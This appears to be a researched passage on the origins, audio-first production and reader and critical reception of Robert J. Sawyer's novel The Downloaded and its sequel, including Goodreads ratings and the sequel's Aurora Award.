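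Sawyer had considered a similar society twenty years earlier in his Neanderthal Parallax trilogy, set partly in a world where Neanderthals survived and modern humans did not. He explained on The Worldshapers, a podcast about writing science fiction, that his Neanderthals are strong enough to kill one another with their bare hands, so he asked how they could live together peacefully. He invented the "alibi archive", which stores recordings from implants that capture every moment of each person's life. He also looked for a way the archive could fail, and decided that the implants cannot transmit from deep underground. The Martians face the same problem of keeping the peace, but because of weapons rather than physical strength.

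The hostile Goodreads reviewer thought the first novel endorsed a surveillance state in a throwaway line, without exploring why anyone becomes an extremist. Sawyer gives the opposing view more attention in the sequel. Roscoe asks whether good behaviour might one day let the survivors move from their distant dome to the Martians' own city: "Do we get paroled?" Reywan replies only that perhaps someday all his dreams will come true.

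An ex-convict named Caleb and several others then petition Roscoe to keep cameras out of the dome. They argue that being watched would make them feel like prisoners again, this time without having done anything to deserve it, and that it would do more psychological harm than good. Reywan persuades the other Martians to watch only the outside, in case anyone sets off to invade.

The compromise is hard to reconcile with the Martians' own rule that privacy is too dangerous to allow, since it gives privacy to a dome full of people they consider violent. They evidently trust distance to protect them, as people on Earth once trusted prison walls. The astronauts, who committed no crime, have to live in the same dome as the murderers. So do the children born since the download, including six-year-old Noah, whom Reywan listens to patiently at the farewell party but will not admit to the city.

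## How the book was made and received

*The Downloaded* grew out of two television projects that never reached the screen. Sawyer tells the story in his essay on the novel's origins.

### Two abandoned projects

In 2008, the Canadian science fiction channel Space was at risk of losing its broadcasting licence because it had not made the Canadian programmes it had promised. To appease the regulator, it commissioned a pilot script from Sawyer. His series, *Earthfall*, was about aliens who had uploaded themselves into a virtual heaven, supposedly for good. When their sun became unstable, they had to download and find another planet, and they settled on Earth. Space loved the script, but the financial crisis hit, the regulator excused the channel, and the project ended. The channel's owner could have kept the rights for seven years, but an executive gave them back at once, so Sawyer was free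 to reuse the idea.

The second project, *Dark Cloud*, was about three artificial intelligences fighting for control of the world. Sawyer had developed it for producer Michael Hirsh, whose company owned it. In April 2019, Anna Gecan, head of original content at Audible Canada, asked Sawyer for ten half-hour scripts in the style of old radio serials. He offered her *Dark Cloud*, and she and her team loved it.

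He withdrew it a year later, on 24 April 2020. He didn't like giving Hirsh part of his fee, and he thought too many other writers were pitting humans against AI, including those of *Westworld*, two *Star Trek* series and the latest *Terminator* film. Gecan said she wanted to work with him whatever the story was. The finished novel still has some of that theme, since the attacker is a robot.

The World Health Organization had declared COVID-19 a pandemic about six weeks earlier. People were working from home, ordering in food and seeing their friends on video calls, and Sawyer thought they were already living uploaded lives. Eventually they would have to download and deal with one another in person, much like the aliens in *Earthfall*. He replaced the aliens Jurteg and Lorsal with the astronauts Jürgen and Letitia. He told *Locus* that the novel is "definitely the COVID pandemic in metaphor".

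The metaphor suits both the astronauts who miss their private worlds and Roscoe, whose confinement outlasted the date he had been promised.

### One voice at a time

Because of the pandemic, Audible couldn't be sure of getting more than one actor into a studio at a time, which ruled out a conventional radio play. Gecan agreed to one continuous story instead of ten separate ones, and with only one voice in each scene it began to sound like a novel. Sawyer asked his agent to protect his right to sell it as a book. After ten weeks of negotiation, Audible got the audiobook and a six-month exclusive. Sawyer kept the film and television rights and could publish the novel in print and as an ebook afterwards.

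Sawyer still had to find a structure. Gregory J. Sinclair, the producer and director, asked him, "Why not do it like *Rashomon*?" In Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Sawyer had never seen it, so he bought a copy and read the two short stories it was based on. He also watched *The Outrage*, an American remake, and enjoyed it more.

Sawyer took the novel's interview form from Kurosawa's *Rashomon* but kept little of the film's uncertainty. Kurosawa never settles which witness to believe, while Sawyer's interviews mostly take turns advancing one story, and by the end the reader knows who attacked Sidorov.

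Audible announced the book for 2021, but Sawyer fell ill in September 2020 and lost a year of work. He finished the manuscript in May 2022, and then Sinclair fell ill too. Audible wanted Canadian actors, and Sinclair suggested Brendan Fraser for Roscoe. When Fraser won the Academy Award for best actor in March 2023, Sawyer thought they had lost their chance to cast him, but Audible spent months negotiating with him. The last recordings were ready in July.

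Vanessa Sears plays Garvey and Luke Kirby plays Haas. Andrew Phung is the robot Penolong, and Colm Feore is Reywan.

### Audio first, then print

By this time Audible had given up on a serial and joined the ten episodes into a single drama of between five and six hours. It came out on 26 October 2023, along with a French version, *Le voyage immobile* ("the motionless journey"). Audible advertised it on television and radio across Canada, and Sawyer says none of his earlier books had received so much promotion. It was in the Audible Plus catalogue, which members can listen to without spending a credit, though Sawyer (2023), in *My new novel is out now!*, told his readers that it was free to anyone with an Audible account.

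The paperback followed on 7 May 2024 from Shadowpaw Press, a small Saskatchewan publisher founded by the science fiction writer Edward Willett. Runté reported that advance orders had forced a second printing before publication. He thought the choice of publisher was significant because Sawyer is one of a growing number of well-known authors who leave large publishers for regional presses and publish their own ebooks.

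A blind reader on Bookrastinating, who doesn't enjoy audiobooks, was bothered that The Downloaded was available only as audio for its first six months. Another reader there found the interviews awkward in prose after a while and suspected they worked better with actors. Most listeners on Goodreads praised the acting, though several found the wind, footsteps and slamming doors distracting.

### What the critics said

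Publishers Weekly called the novel a "triumph of a postapocalyptic tale" and praised its rising stakes, twists and humour. Its review contained no criticism, and Sawyer says it was starred. According to Author Wars, Sean C. W. Korsgaard reviewed the book in the September–October 2024 issue of the science fiction magazine Analog.

Sawyer also says the book made New Scientist's list of the month's best science fiction, Parade's list of the week's best new books and CBC Books' summer reading list. Such lists are useful publicity, but they are not reviews. Flood (2024), in *The best new science fiction books of May 2024*, explains that the New Scientist list starts with a search through publishers' catalogues. The May 2024 list appeared six days before the paperback.

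The novel reached number one on the Calgary Herald's fiction list, and Sawyer credits a radio interview in Winnipeg with a second week on the bestseller list. He visited both cities on his book tour that May, which probably helped, so neither placing is strong evidence of sales in the rest of the country.

Some of the warmest reviews came from people with a connection to Sawyer. A columnist at Amazing Stories calls him a friend and had read the book three times by publication day. The magazine's *CLUBHOUSE* reviewer got an advance copy from Sawyer, read it in one sitting, and compared his philosophy with Cicero's. Both disclosed these connections. Shelley A. Leedahl, who doesn't usually read science fiction, enjoyed the book as a "romp" in a review for SaskBooks, which also sells it.

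### Why did some listeners hate it?

Most Goodreads readers liked the first book but were much less enthusiastic than the critics. The sequel's Goodreads scores are lower.

| Goodreads ratings | *The Downloaded* (29 March 2026) | *The Downloaded 2* (19 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 5,319 | 986 |
| Average out of 5 | 3.59 | 3.44 |
| Four or five stars | 56% | 47% |
| Three stars | 32% | 37% |
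| One or two stars | 12% | 16% |

The five comments displayed on Audible's British page are similarly mixed. Three are favourable, one calls the book "rubbish", and one praises the story and the performances but complains of "woke propaganda".

Sawyer offered an explanation in *My Favorite Bit* the week the paperback came out. He said his regular readers know that he is a "bleeding-heart left-wing liberal Canadian", and that people who dislike that don't buy his books. But the free audiobook reached tens of thousands of people who had never heard of him, many of them drawn by Fraser. He concluded that a sizable number of these listeners disliked having an African American woman as a starship captain, and that lots of them "really, really dislike transgender people".

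He is right about how the book found its audience. One Goodreads reviewer got it only because of Fraser, and another chose it because it was short, free and had Fraser in it. He is also right that some listeners were hostile to Valentina. One puts "her" in quotation marks and calls her former name her "actual name". Another complains of a "shoehorned in trans character".

There is much less evidence for what he says about Garvey. None of the first thirty reviews on the paperback's Goodreads page objects to a Black woman being captain. The closest are two complaints about being lectured on prejudice against women and Black people in senior jobs. One reviewer who was tired of hearing about gender says she was excited whenever it was Garvey's turn to speak. Listeners who disliked a Black captain may have kept their reasons to themselves or given them elsewhere.

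About a third of those thirty reviewers complain about politics or preaching, and about as many say the book is too short or feels rushed. The second complaint often comes from people who enjoyed the book. One fan's only criticism was that it wasn't longer, and a reader who gave it four stars said another hundred pages or so would easily have earned it a fifth. A hostile reviewer thought Sawyer could have made one or two of his themes moving if he had left out the rest.

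The free audiobook also can't explain the reaction of advance readers on NetGalley, science fiction readers who asked to review the book in print. Their complaints are much the same. One describes "another lecture wrapped around a short story" and misses the real science she expects from the genre. Another, who has enjoyed many of Sawyer's other books, finds the technical ideas too thin to be compelling.

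The characters' anger at people who refused masks or vaccines during the COVID pandemic annoyed several reviewers. One thought it absurd that anybody would still care after 500 years. That is a little unfair, since the characters have lived through only a few of those years and the novel gives them a more recent outbreak, COVID-50. But Sawyer told Locus that he wrote his pandemic metaphor "without having a plague of any sort" and without hitting readers on the head with it. The novel's repeated references to COVID make both claims hard to accept. In the same interview, he said the real pandemic could have ended much sooner "if people had been sensible", so readers who heard his own opinions in the characters' speeches were probably right.

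Some of the criticism comes from readers who wanted the book to be more progressive. In the longest hostile review on Goodreads, the reviewer says this is not a "bleeding heart" novel, because it is so casual about privacy and prisoners' rights. The same reviewer hoped that by 2059 people would be more comfortable with a trans colleague than Sawyer's characters are. A reader who loved Roscoe and Valentina's romance made a similar point and later raised her rating to five stars.

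Other objections concern plausibility rather than politics. One reader asked why the computer and the robots survived a pulse that wiped out the world's electronics. Another wondered why starving people from the city didn't overrun the Mennonites, who refuse to defend themselves. Two readers scoffed at eating food that had been in a freezer for 500 years. That objection is weaker, because food that stays properly frozen remains safe more or less indefinitely, though it might not taste very good.

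Admirers see the book's speed as a strength. One NetGalley reader liked that it touches on ideas without digging into them, because most people live that way and still have to make decisions. A Goodreads reader thought Sawyer explained difficult concepts concisely without dumbing them down. The science fiction writer Scott Overton gave the book five stars and found its characters "fully-fleshed people". That description fits Roscoe better than the other convicts, from whom one Goodreads reader heard little but "background screaming".

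### The sequel

Sawyer announced the audiobook of *The Downloaded 2* on 23 October 2025, and Shadowpaw published the paperback on 19 May 2026. According to NetGalley, Fraser and Sears returned to the audiobook cast, joined by Lior Maharjan and Cerise Handspiker. One fan of Valentina was sorry that a new actor played her and that her accent was gone.

The published reviews were friendly. The columnist at Amazing Stories, who disclosed his friendship with Sawyer and his free copy, chuckled at each new complication. In Bewildering Stories, Alison McBain called the book a "fun adventure" and recommended it. The advance praise on Sawyer's page for the book is less independent because it includes quotes from Fraser and Sears.

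On Goodreads, the sequel disappointed many people who had liked the first book. One had given *The Downloaded* five stars and wished it were possible to give the sequel a negative score. Another had read seven of Sawyer's novels and thought this was by far the worst. Readers who hate a book don't usually read its sequel, so a sequel's average rating would normally rise, which makes the drop here look worse than its size alone would. Sawyer's explanation for the first book's bad reviews doesn't account for the drop, because these readers knew what kind of book to expect.

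Some of them still objected to Valentina, whose story is more central this time. Others found the plot convoluted, or wondered why people from 2059 quote only twentieth-century films. A more sympathetic reader thought the first book had more impact because its ideas were bigger, but she was gripped by Roscoe's family troubles and wanted a third book. On Goodreads, the reviewer Joe Karpierz called the sequel "fantastic" and complained only that it was too short.

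SFADB's *Robert J Sawyer Titles*, part of a science fiction awards database, lists no nominations for *The Downloaded*. The sequel won the 2026 Aurora Award for Best Novel, according to Quill & Quire's *Winners named for 2026 Aurora Awards* (2026). The Auroras are Canada's national science fiction and fantasy awards. *Aurora Award for Best Novel* lists eight earlier wins for Sawyer in the English-language novel category.

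Members of the Canadian Science Fiction and Fantasy Association choose the Aurora Award winners. Sawyer (2026), in *Aurora Awards voting now open*, says any Canadian citizen or permanent resident can join for ten Canadian dollars a year. People who pay to vote on Canadian science fiction are likely to know Sawyer's work already, unlike many who downloaded the first book for Fraser. But one Goodreads reader who reviewed the sequel as an Aurora nominee recommended the first book instead, and suspected that Sawyer wrote the sequel only because the first had sold well.
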